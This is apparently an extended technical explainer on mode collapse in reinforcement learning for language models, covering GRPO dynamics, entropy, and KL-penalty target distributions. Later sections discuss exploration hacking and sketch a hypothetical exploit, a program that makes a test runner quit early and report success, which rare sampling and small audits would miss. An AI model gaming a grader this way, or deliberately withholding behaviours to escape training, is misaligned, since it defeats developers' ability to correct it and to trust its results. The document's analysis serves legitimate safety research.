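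GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies every logit's change on a prompt by the same factor. This alters how fast the logits move along this route but not the route itself. Real training differs from the calculation in other ways. d'Aliberti and colleagues list what their version of the model omits, including clipping, finite step sizes, the optimiser's behaviour and parameter sharing between strategies.

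### What chance adds

Real algorithms estimate the gradient from a handful of rollouts, and noise in the estimate can break a perfect tie. In a small controlled test, Lochab and colleagues gave several correct outputs equal probability and trained with GRPO. The policy collapsed onto whichever correct output happened to appear most often in the early samples. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, in which gene variants spread or die out by chance even when they don't affect survival. The typical fluctuation grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size.

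A working strategy can lose probability when it is missing from a group of samples. Suppose a policy uses method A 80% of the time, method B 10% and failing code 10%, and a group of eight contains seven A programs and one failure. GRPO gives each A program an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. With a step size of 0.4, the logit for method A rises by 0.13, the logit for failing code falls by the same amount, and the logit for method B does not change. The pass rate rises from 90% to 92%, but method B drops from 10% to 9.1% because method A gains more probability than failing code loses.

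Chance works in both directions, and a group with more than its share of B programs would help method B. But the average effect over many groups still favours the more common method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update while missing a particular correct strategy altogether. If the policy succeeds with probability μ and uses the strategy successfully with probability τ, the chance for a group of N is

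$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

For method B in the first worked example, with μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the chance that a group produces an update without sampling B is 36% for groups of two, 52% for groups of four, 41% for groups of eight and 3% for groups of 32. In very small groups, all the samples often get the same score, so there is no update, while large groups usually include method B. Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct outputs rose at every group size, but intermediate sizes concentrated it on the fewest outputs. They warn that the range of harmful group sizes depends on the starting distribution and that the specific numbers do not carry over to language models.

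Noise may also explain why the one-layer transformer described earlier, which was trained to find paths, kept losing variety after it reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. If every rollout earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm subtracts no baseline, each rollout still makes its own strategy more likely. These effects cancel on average but not in any particular run, and nothing pulls the policy back towards an even split between strategies.

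### The claim that collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that insufficient exploration is the wrong diagnosis and that the fault lies in maximising expected reward. Their central theorem concerns the ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes i and j with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

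This follows from the rule for logits, since the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits. Sinha and colleagues assume infinitely small steps, so probabilities and advantages change continuously. The worked step held both at their starting values for a whole unit of time and took the ratio from 3 to 3.38. The continuous version would reach about 3.41 in the same time, because the gap between A and B widens on the way. Like the worked step, the theorem uses exact gradients and gives each outcome its own logit.

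An experiment on a grid supports the diagnosis. Two destinations paid the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training, even so it ended up going to the first destination nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. Failure to discover the second destination cannot account for that result. (Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs.)

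The paper's wider claims go beyond its theorem. It describes the growth of the ratio as exponential, but with pass-or-fail rewards the advantage of a successful strategy shrinks as the pass rate rises. In the worked example, the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate of 0.12 at the start, 0.07 at a 90% pass rate and 0.009 at 99%. The abstract's claim that the logarithm of the ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward contradicts the theorem, because it implies that the ratio between equally rewarded outcomes stays constant.

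The rule in the abstract does hold for a different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. The rescaling cancels the factor $p_i$, so each logit changes in proportion to its advantage alone. In the worked example, A and B would both gain 0.6 and their ratio would stay at 3. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) shows that this algorithm multiplies each strategy's starting probability by $e^{\tau f}$, where τ measures training time and f is the strategy's average success over all prompts, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Strategies with exactly equal average success therefore keep the same relative probabilities, so the claim that collapse occurs under any optimisation algorithm is too strong.

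However, even a small difference in success rate lets one strategy displace another. If method A solves 50% of all problems and method B 45%, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 20 by the time τ reaches 60. Method B fades even if it is the only method that works on some problems. Liu proves that when every strategy is the sole solver of some prompts, any update that raises average success must lower success on at least one prompt. This can explain why pass@k falls at large k even when no two strategies are exactly equal.

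It is unclear which rule describes large language models better. Liu argues that GRPO stays close to the natural-gradient result and supports this with numerical checks, while Sinha and colleagues analyse the ordinary gradient. Both study idealised policies, and a network with billions of shared parameters follows neither rule exactly.

With the ordinary gradient, a common strategy can even widen its lead over a better one. Suppose a strategy used half the time earns 0.8, one used 5% of the time earns 1, and the rest of the attempts earn nothing. The first strategy's logit rises by 0.175 per unit of time and the second's by only 0.028. *On the Global Convergence Rates* proves that exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best strategy when there is only one. After t steps, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most 5/(tc²), where c is the lowest probability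 the best strategy has had so far. This bound is 100 times larger when c is 0.05 than when it is 0.5, so convergence may take very long. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) uses similar dynamics to argue that long training can first suppress a rare but better answer and later promote it. That recovery requires a difference in reward, so it doesn't help a strategy that is only as good as the dominant one.

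### Why entropy usually falls

The same dynamics explain much of the fall in entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the change in entropy during one small step is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the options whose logits rise are the ones that are already likely. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the change in a logit, Δz, is proportional to probability times advantage. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. They fitted a curve relating performance R to entropy H, R = −a·e^H + b, which implies that performance reaches a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. The fit alone doesn't show that reducing entropy causes the gains, because entropy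 also falls as a side effect of getting more answers right.

In the worked step, the covariance is negative and entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the split between the two good methods becomes more uneven. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that explains this. Raising an option's logit reduces entropy if the option's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and increases entropy if it is below. At the start, this threshold is 0.41. Training raises the logits of methods A and B, which are both below the threshold, and lowers the logit of failing code, which is above it, so all three changes increase entropy. Once the policy has reached 80% A, 10% B and 10% failing code, the threshold is 0.53. Raising method A's logit and lowering failing code's now both reduce entropy, and together they outweigh the small increase from raising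 method B's.

Large models seem to spend most of their training in that later condition. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using GRPO. Its average token entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and approached zero. They estimated each token's contribution and found that, in this early period, updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it. The pattern was much the same whether the algorithm made eight updates per batch of rollouts or only one.

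The covariance formula is mathematically sound for a softmax policy and small steps, but how well it predicts entropy in practice is disputed. Cui and colleagues say that the measured covariances matched the changes in entropy exactly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak rank correlations between the two, and suggests that the derivation doesn't carry over because it assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a more complicated optimiser.

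### When a whole group scores alike

As the first section described, a GRPO group in which every rollout earns the same reward produces no update. *ExTra* (2026) adds one qualification: a KL penalty, if the developer uses one, can still move the policy. A group of G rollouts scores alike with probability

$$\sum_v \Pr(\text{reward} = v)^G$$

With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight attempts, the chance that every attempt in a group passes is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. These groups provide no gradient, and neither do groups in which every attempt fails, as can happen on hard problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* describes a case in which 85% of groups provided no gradient at the worst point because the model so rarely succeeded.

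The sum depends only on rewards, so eight passing programs give the same sum whether they use one method or several. Training therefore does not push a policy that always passes with method A further towards A or back towards B. Collapse that happened while some rollouts were still failing becomes fixed once they all succeed.

A policy can also stop learning on a problem before solving it. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) followed a GRPO run that trained a model to choose tools for genomics questions. The share of groups without a learning signal rose from 66.9% to 80.0% while policy entropy fell by more than two-thirds. Wrong answers accounted for 54% of the probability of drawing such a group. On 6.7% of all questions, the policy was wrong and its groups carried no signal, even though choosing a different set of the available tools would have corrected the answer.

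### Turner and Einhorn's objection to the advantage

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn blame the advantage formula, which they argue lets a model draw unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event. In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5, and the two words start out equally likely. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the average reward, starting at 0, and subtracts it from each reward to get the advantage. After each attempt, it adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit and replaces the estimate with the reward just received.

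| Attempt | Word | Baseline | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

Each "party" lowers the baseline, so the next "wedding" does better than expected, and each "wedding" raises the baseline again. The gap between the logits grows without limit, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

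Turner's alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), replaces the baseline with a prediction of the reward for the word chosen. The first time the model chooses "wedding", the advantage is 1, and the first time it chooses "party", the advantage is 0.5. After that the predictions are correct, so every advantage is zero. The logits stop at 1 and 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of about 62%. Because the baseline depends on the action, it doesn't cancel out of the gradient, so ACTDE doesn't maximise expected reward. Turner intends this, since he wants a reward to shift the policy by a fixed amount from its starting point.

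Einhorn compared ACTDE with PPO on an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. He used a tiny three-layer transformer that played against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between the two moves the best strategy. PPO learned to alternate immediately. ACTDE reliably avoided settling on a single strategy, but its results varied from trial to trial. It tended to alternate early on, then drift towards random choices over as many as 10,000 epochs. After a test with different payoffs, Turner and Einhorn leaned towards thinking that ACTDE ends up at a uniform policy, which would preserve variety by losing any preference for better moves. They also tried to compare the methods on a text adventure game, but the models never learned to play it.

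Two commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One called the oscillating baseline irrelevant and blamed exploration, because the algorithm acts greedily on what it has seen so far. The other said the advantage is defined correctly and called the oscillation a textbook result of setting the baseline's learning rate to 1, as the example does. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example. A third commenter pointed out that total collapse is sometimes desirable, as when one action saves a life and the other is murder.

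The exact gradient settles part of this dispute. If the baseline always equals the true average reward and "wedding" has probability p, the gap between the two logits grows at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is always positive, and the gap grows without limit, though ever more slowly. The growth therefore does not require the oscillation. Nor would more exploration stop it, because the policy already samples both words. More exploration would matter for a third completion that the model never tries, such as "party at Chuck-E-Cheese", to which Turner and Einhorn assign a reward of 2.

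The example also differs from mode collapse in the strict sense, because "wedding" earns twice as much reward as "party". If both words earned 1, the baseline would reach 1 after the first attempt and every later advantage would be zero, so the probability of whichever word was chosen first would stay at 73%.

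## What KL and entropy penalties preserve

Under a pass-or-fail reward alone, every mix of successful strategies scores equally well. Adding a KL penalty makes exactly one policy optimal, which researchers call the target distribution. Comparing trained policies with this target helps to distinguish collapse caused by the objective from collapse caused by the training process.

### Deriving the target distribution

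The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one. Writing R(y) as β times the logarithm of $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

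The values in the denominator do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution G:

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The KL-penalised reward is therefore highest when the policy equals G. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this well-known result.

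On the median task, with the starting policy as the reference model, the target distribution looks like this:

| β | Pass rate | Method A | Method B | Visible tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 52.8% | 26.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 59.6% | 29.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

A smaller β raises the pass rate, but in every row the passing programs still divide 60%, 30% and 10%, as they did before training. The penalty therefore preserves the shares of both method B and the visible-tests trick.

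### Comparing two outputs

Dividing G for one output by G for another cancels Z and leaves a formula that needs only the reference model and the rewards:

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1. If one is nine times as likely as the other in the reference model, it is still nine times as likely in the target, whether β is 1 or 0.001. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but it doesn't make the rarer output more likely relative to the other.

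If two outputs are equally likely in the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target depends on the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.01, the ratio is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1 to 1, at a β of 0.1, and $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, at a β of 0.001. Gaps much smaller than β hardly affect the target, while much larger ones all but eliminate the lower-scoring output. A small β therefore makes the target very sensitive to minor differences in a reward model's scores.

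When one output has a higher reward but another is more likely in the reference model, one value of β makes them equally likely in the trained policy. For example, if one output is nine times as likely in the reference model and the other earns 0.1 more reward, that value is 0.1 divided by ln 9, or about 0.046. The higher-reward output is more likely below this value and less likely above it. In a simulation with two high-reward regions, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the more likely region would switch at a β of 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

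### Collapse as the correct optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the usual objective, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not prevent collapse. In the ICLR 2026 version, they add that this holds regardless of the training algorithm. They identify two common settings where this happens: weak regularisation with varied rewards, and equal rewards with very different reference probabilities.

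Only the first of these is mode collapse in the sense of losing variety. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and a 9 to 1 split does not meet that definition. But if the reference model had the same split, the effective number of strategies was 1.38 before training and is still 1.38 in the target, so the optimum has kept an existing imbalance rather than created one. Their remedy, MARA, rescales rewards to correct the imbalance. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target likewise keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. *SAGE* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of KL-regularised RLVR when it describes the method as increasingly concentrating probability where the reference model already has most of it, although that may describe the path of training.

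GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to reply with 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several seeds and coefficients, some as low as 0.001, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model already favoured. The target distribution keeps 1 and 2 in the reference model's proportions, so unless those were already extreme, the runs became more skewed than their target.

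The results on open-ended chat were milder. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 3.96 functionally distinct answers per prompt, down from 4.01, a difference well within the margin of error. But a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

Overshooting is easy because a small β barely penalises it. For example, suppose two policies always pass the median task, but one has the target mix and a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting policy, while the other uses only method A and has a divergence of 1.20. At a β of 0.04, the second policy's objective is 0.02 lower, a difference equal to a two-percentage-point drop in the pass rate. At a β of 0.001, it is 0.0005 lower.

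The penalty's effect on each training step is just as small. In the earlier example of exact gradient ascent, the log ratio of A to B was growing at a rate of 0.07 when the pass rate reached 90%. A KL penalty would reduce that rate by 0.36β, which is 0.014, or about a fifth, when β is 0.04. This drift fades as failures disappear, so exact gradient ascent with the penalty would eventually restore the original ratio of 3 to 1. A real run may stop long before then. A real run also estimates the penalty from its own rollouts, and few groups contain method B once it is rare.

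*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) makes the same point using the gradient. The reward term is divided by β, so it dominates when β is small, and training then reduces variety even when the target is diverse. When β is zero, the penalty disappears and nothing in the objective protects variety. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe the KL penalty as only opposing a pressure that comes from expected reward, so developers have to tune it carefully.

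### An entropy bonus has the same sensitivity to reward

Some developers add a bonus for the policy's entropy, weighted by a coefficient η. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the same derivation applies with that distribution as the reference. The target is then proportional to $e^{R(y)/\eta}$.

Under an entropy penalty, outputs with equal rewards get equal probability, however rare they were before training. But a reward gap has the same effect as it did under the KL penalty. With η at 0.001, a gap of 0.01 makes the higher-reward output about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

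The share of right answers falls quickly as η rises, because most possible texts are worthless. Suppose wrong answers outnumber right ones by 10^100 to 1, a modest figure for long answers. The target produces a right answer at least 90% of the time only if η is about 0.0043 or lower. At that value, an answer whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's is about 10 times as likely, and one whose reward is 0.1 higher is about 12 billion times as likely.

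A target that gives every text equal probability favors strategies that can be written in more ways. If there are 1,000 ways to write method A and 10 ways to write method B, the target gives method A 100 times the probability of method B.

GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the target for an objective with both terms:

$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

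If the KL and entropy coefficients are equal, the probability ratio between two outputs with the same reward is the square root of their ratio in the reference model, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. When rewards differ, the effect of the gap depends on the sum of the coefficients. With both at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between outputs that are equally likely in the reference model gives a ratio of 148 to 1.

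### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty discussed so far averages over the policy's outputs and is called the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's outputs instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of any output the reference model can produce approaches zero, whereas dropping an output adds only a finite amount to reverse KL. Forward KL therefore has a reputation for "mass covering" and reverse KL for "mode seeking". *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments that fit this reputation. Training with a reverse-KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while training with forward KL produced several. Pass@k fell with reverse KL or no penalty, but forward KL and a related divergence improved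 both pass@1 and pass@k.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the reputation comes from a different problem, fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to match both peaks can do so under either divergence. In reinforcement learning, the choice of divergence changes the target itself. With a forward-KL penalty, the target is

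$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with the same reward still keep their reference ratio, so forward KL does not raise a rare strategy to the level of a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is generally not the gradient of a forward KL divergence towards any fixed target, which is another reason not to rely on the usual intuition.

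For unequal rewards, however, the choice of divergence can matter a great deal. This table gives the target ratio for two outputs that each have a probability of 50% in the reference model:

| Reward gap | β | Ratio with reverse KL | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

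GX-Chen and colleagues say that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. A 20 to 1 split puts 95% of the probability on one output, but the other still appears in about one sample out of 21, so training can act on it.

Forward KL also preserves bad outputs. On the median task with a β of 0.04, samples from the forward-KL target are still failing code 2% of the time, compared with about once in 70 billion samples from the reverse-KL target.

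*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) favours forward KL for another reason. It argues that reverse KL confines the policy to outputs the reference model can already produce. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy can produce an output to which the reference model gives zero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward-KL target can include such outputs, but only if they have a higher reward than anything the reference model can produce. The strict limit under reverse KL seldom applies to language models, since they give almost every text some probability.

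### What GRPO's penalty computes

A training run that its developers describe as using reverse KL may instead follow the gradient of forward KL. The standard GRPO code estimates the reverse KL divergence from rollouts and differentiates the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the estimate is correct on average but its gradient is that of the forward divergence. (They swap the two names and call this one "reverse".) *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the same result for on-policy training. In Tang and Munos's small simulations, policies trained this way converged to the forward-KL target.

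In language model training, the software applies the penalty token by token to text that the policy wrote. Tang and Munos find that this does not give the gradient of either divergence over whole answers.

Shah and colleagues compared four versions of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The version with the correct gradient, which subtracts the logarithm of the probability ratio from the reward, produced models that did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Differentiating that logarithm directly adds noise but no regularisation, because its average effect is zero, and it made several runs unstable. GRPO's version trained stably despite its incorrect gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a way to keep GRPO's estimate of the divergence while correcting its gradient. Experiments "with a KL penalty" are therefore not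 always comparable, and some may have had no effective penalty.

### Nonzero probability and usable probability

Some papers claim that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for each. They prove that if the reference model gives every output a positive probability, so does the optimal policy. This follows from the formula for G, since a positive number times an exponential is positive. They conclude that the model writing the errors cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

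The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit how small the probabilities can be. Two outputs that are equally likely in the reference model and differ by 0.01 in reward both have positive probability at a β of 0.001. The lower-scoring one has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so with eight rollouts per group it would appear about once in 2,750 groups. With a gap of 0.1, no training run would sample it. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the coefficient approaches zero.

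*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that the best strategy can reach any share of the probability short of 100% if its lead in reward is a large enough finite multiple of β. The proof covers KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With reverse KL, a strategy that has a 10% share in the reference model reaches 99% once its lead in reward is about 6.8 times β. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, because the remaining strategies can share 1% of the probability and still all be possible.

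Huang, Xu and Li also found that adding either penalty to GRPO did not prevent an eventual sharp drop in accuracy on AIME 2026 problems in Qwen and Phi models. This is weaker evidence about strategies than the theorem is, since accuracy can drop for other reasons. The theorem does not cover exact ties, where the reward gap is zero.

### What preserving variety costs

The clearest case of a KL penalty preserving variety is the path-finding experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their small transformer ended up producing only one path for each pair of points when trained without a penalty. With the penalty, it kept producing many different correct paths over 100 samples, but its accuracy on the training pairs stayed below 100%. A stronger penalty gave more variety and lower accuracy.

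Without the penalty, continued training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pairs as variety disappeared. The penalty reduced this overfitting but also limited how much the model could improve.

This experiment favoured the penalty because the reference model could already produce several good routes for each training pair, and every valid route earned the same reward.

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the trained policy that resembles the target distribution, but it applies to single steps along a path and replaces the reward with the chance that a step leads to a valid path. Training can therefore change the relative probabilities of two steps even when every valid path earns a reward of exactly 1. If one step leads to a valid path 50% of the time and another 45%, and training cannot change those rates, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 makes the ratio of the first step's probability to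 the second's 148 times what it was in the reference model.

The formula also explains why the penalty suits a capable reference model. The penalty keeps a valid step that the reference model seldom takes from becoming arbitrarily rare, but it also keeps that step from becoming very common. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why reports about KL penalties conflict, since the penalties help when the reference model is already good and hold training back when it is weak.

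The same trade-off appears in the target distribution for a pass-or-fail task. At a β of 0.2, the target pass rate is 99.3% if the reference model passes half the time, but only 60% if it passes 1% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the 60% to 99.6% without changing the target's mix of correct answers, but it also halves the penalty for drifting from that mix during training.

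## Why training cannot correct a strategy it never samples

When mode collapse makes a strategy rare, it seldom appears in the rollouts, so on-policy training seldom rewards or penalises it. One proposed remedy is a training method that prevents rewarding strategies from becoming rare.

A reader proposed this in 2025, in a comment on a forum post by Ryan Greenblatt that Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* recommends. Greenblatt's post considers whether a model might deliberately avoid some behaviour in training, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies directly. But the argument also applies to strategies that disappear by accident.

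The discussion began with a simpler remedy, having the model imitate good human work before reinforcement learning starts. Imitation makes the model try the strategies that experts commonly use, but it does little for strategies that no expert knows. For those, the commenter could think of only one solution, a method that keeps a broad distribution over all the strategies that earn good reward. A strategy would then be missing only if its expected reward were low.

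The comment is a few sentences long. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. On-policy training judges only the behaviour that the policy samples.
2. Mode collapse makes other rewarding strategies so rare that they do not appear in the samples.
3. Training then fails to penalise the harmful strategies among them and fails to reinforce the better ones.
4. These strategies can return when the favoured strategy stops working or the situation changes.
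5. If a training method keeps every high-reward strategy at a usable probability, the absence of a strategy shows that it earns little.

### What training can judge

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so an answer it never samples adds nothing to the gradient estimate. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* contrasts this with supervised learning, where the training data is fixed. A developer who notices a gap in a fixed dataset can write the missing example. In reinforcement learning, even a perfect rule against a trick has no direct effect until a rollout uses the trick.

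In a 2026 forum post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues list the conditions for reinforcement learning to directly remove an unwanted behaviour. Training must include prompts that could bring the behaviour out, and on those prompts the policy must sometimes do something else. That difference must change the reward, the change in reward must produce an update, and the update must carry over to other inputs. If any of these conditions fails, the behaviour can survive, and ordinary flaws in a training setup are enough to make one fail.

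Collapse can prevent training from correcting an unwanted strategy. If the policy nearly always uses that strategy, GRPO has nothing to compare it with and makes no update, even when every rollout in a group earns 0. Brown and colleagues point out that plain REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts, can discourage a behaviour without an example of the alternative. In the toy policy, though, the update to a strategy's score is proportional to the total probability of the other strategies. When the policy uses the unwanted strategy 99.99% of the time, a penalty of 1 lowers that strategy's score by only a ten-thousandth of the step size.

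Training also fails to correct an unwanted strategy when that strategy is rare. The policy then does something else in every rollout, so the grader never receives the behaviour it is supposed to penalise.

### How rare is too rare

If a strategy has probability p and the policy stays fixed, the chance that it appears at least once in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a million rollouts, this gives:

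| Probability of the strategy | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

A strategy needs a probability of about 3/n per rollout to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in n rollouts. Only rollouts on prompts that allow the strategy count toward n. If 1% of the training prompts allow it, a million rollouts include 10,000 that count, and a strategy with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on those prompts has a 9.5% chance of appearing.

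Training can suppress a strategy that it rarely samples. Suppose the toy policy trains with groups of eight and a step size of 0.4, and the grader gives one rare strategy a reward of 0 while the dominant one always passes. Each time the rare strategy appears in a group, the update cuts its probability by about 23%. If that probability starts at 1 in 1,000, about 21 appearances over a million rollouts would reduce it to roughly 1 in 260,000.

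The strategy also appears less often as penalties reduce its probability. In this example, ten times as much training makes the strategy only about ten times rarer, so direct correction tends to leave an unwanted strategy just below the rate that training can detect. Clipping can slow correction further. Brown and colleagues note that aggressive clipping limits how far a single rare event can move the policy within one batch, however large the difference in reward.

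Whether collapse makes a strategy that rare depends on what causes the collapse. Exact gradient ascent on strategies with equal rewards does not. In the earlier example, where method A starts at 30% and method B at 10%, method B's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. At a pass rate of 99.9%, method B still has a probability of 1.3%, which is easy to sample. Its probability would reach 1 in 100 million only if the policy failed less than once in a million billion attempts, which no training run achieves.

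A small difference in reward can make an output extremely rare when the KL penalty is weak. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the target distribution of KL-penalised training. If two outputs are equally likely in the reference model and β is 0.001, an output whose reward is 0.018 lower than the other's has a probability of about 1 in 100 million under that target. At a β of 0.04, its reward would have to be 0.74 lower to make it that rare. The second premise is therefore most plausible when rewards are graded and the penalty is weak or absent, and least plausible when rewards are exactly tied and the run is short. The small models that Yu and colleagues trained kept most of their strategies.

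Many strategies are already rare before reinforcement learning begins. Preventing collapse doesn't help training sample them, because a method that preserves the starting proportions leaves a strategy with a probability of 1 in 100 million just as rare.

### What goes unpenalised and unreinforced

A rare strategy that earns full reward may be an exploit or a better solution than the one the policy uses. For example, the median task could have a fifth strategy, a program that makes the test runner quit early and report success. It doesn't compute the median, but the grader gives it a reward of 1, so the algorithm would not penalise it. If its probability were 1 in 100,000, it would appear about ten times in a million rollouts. People who audit rollouts usually sample far fewer than the algorithm does, and someone who read 1,000 of the programs would have only a 1% chance of seeing the exploit.

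Concentrating on a few strategies also keeps a model from discovering better ones, as Hamid and colleagues note.

The wedding example in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* shows how training can make a better answer less likely to be sampled. The completion "wedding" gets a reward of 1 and "party" gets 0.5, but "party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would get 2. To reach the best completion, the model must first write "party". If it then continues with "at Chuck-E-Cheese" with probability q, the average reward for writing "party" is 0.5 + 1.5q, which exceeds the reward for "wedding" only if q is above one third. If q is below one third, training on average makes "party" less likely, so the best completion has fewer chances to appear. A few lucky samples could still reverse this, because any rollout with a reward of 2 would strongly reinforce both "party" and its continuation.

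### Patching the coding task

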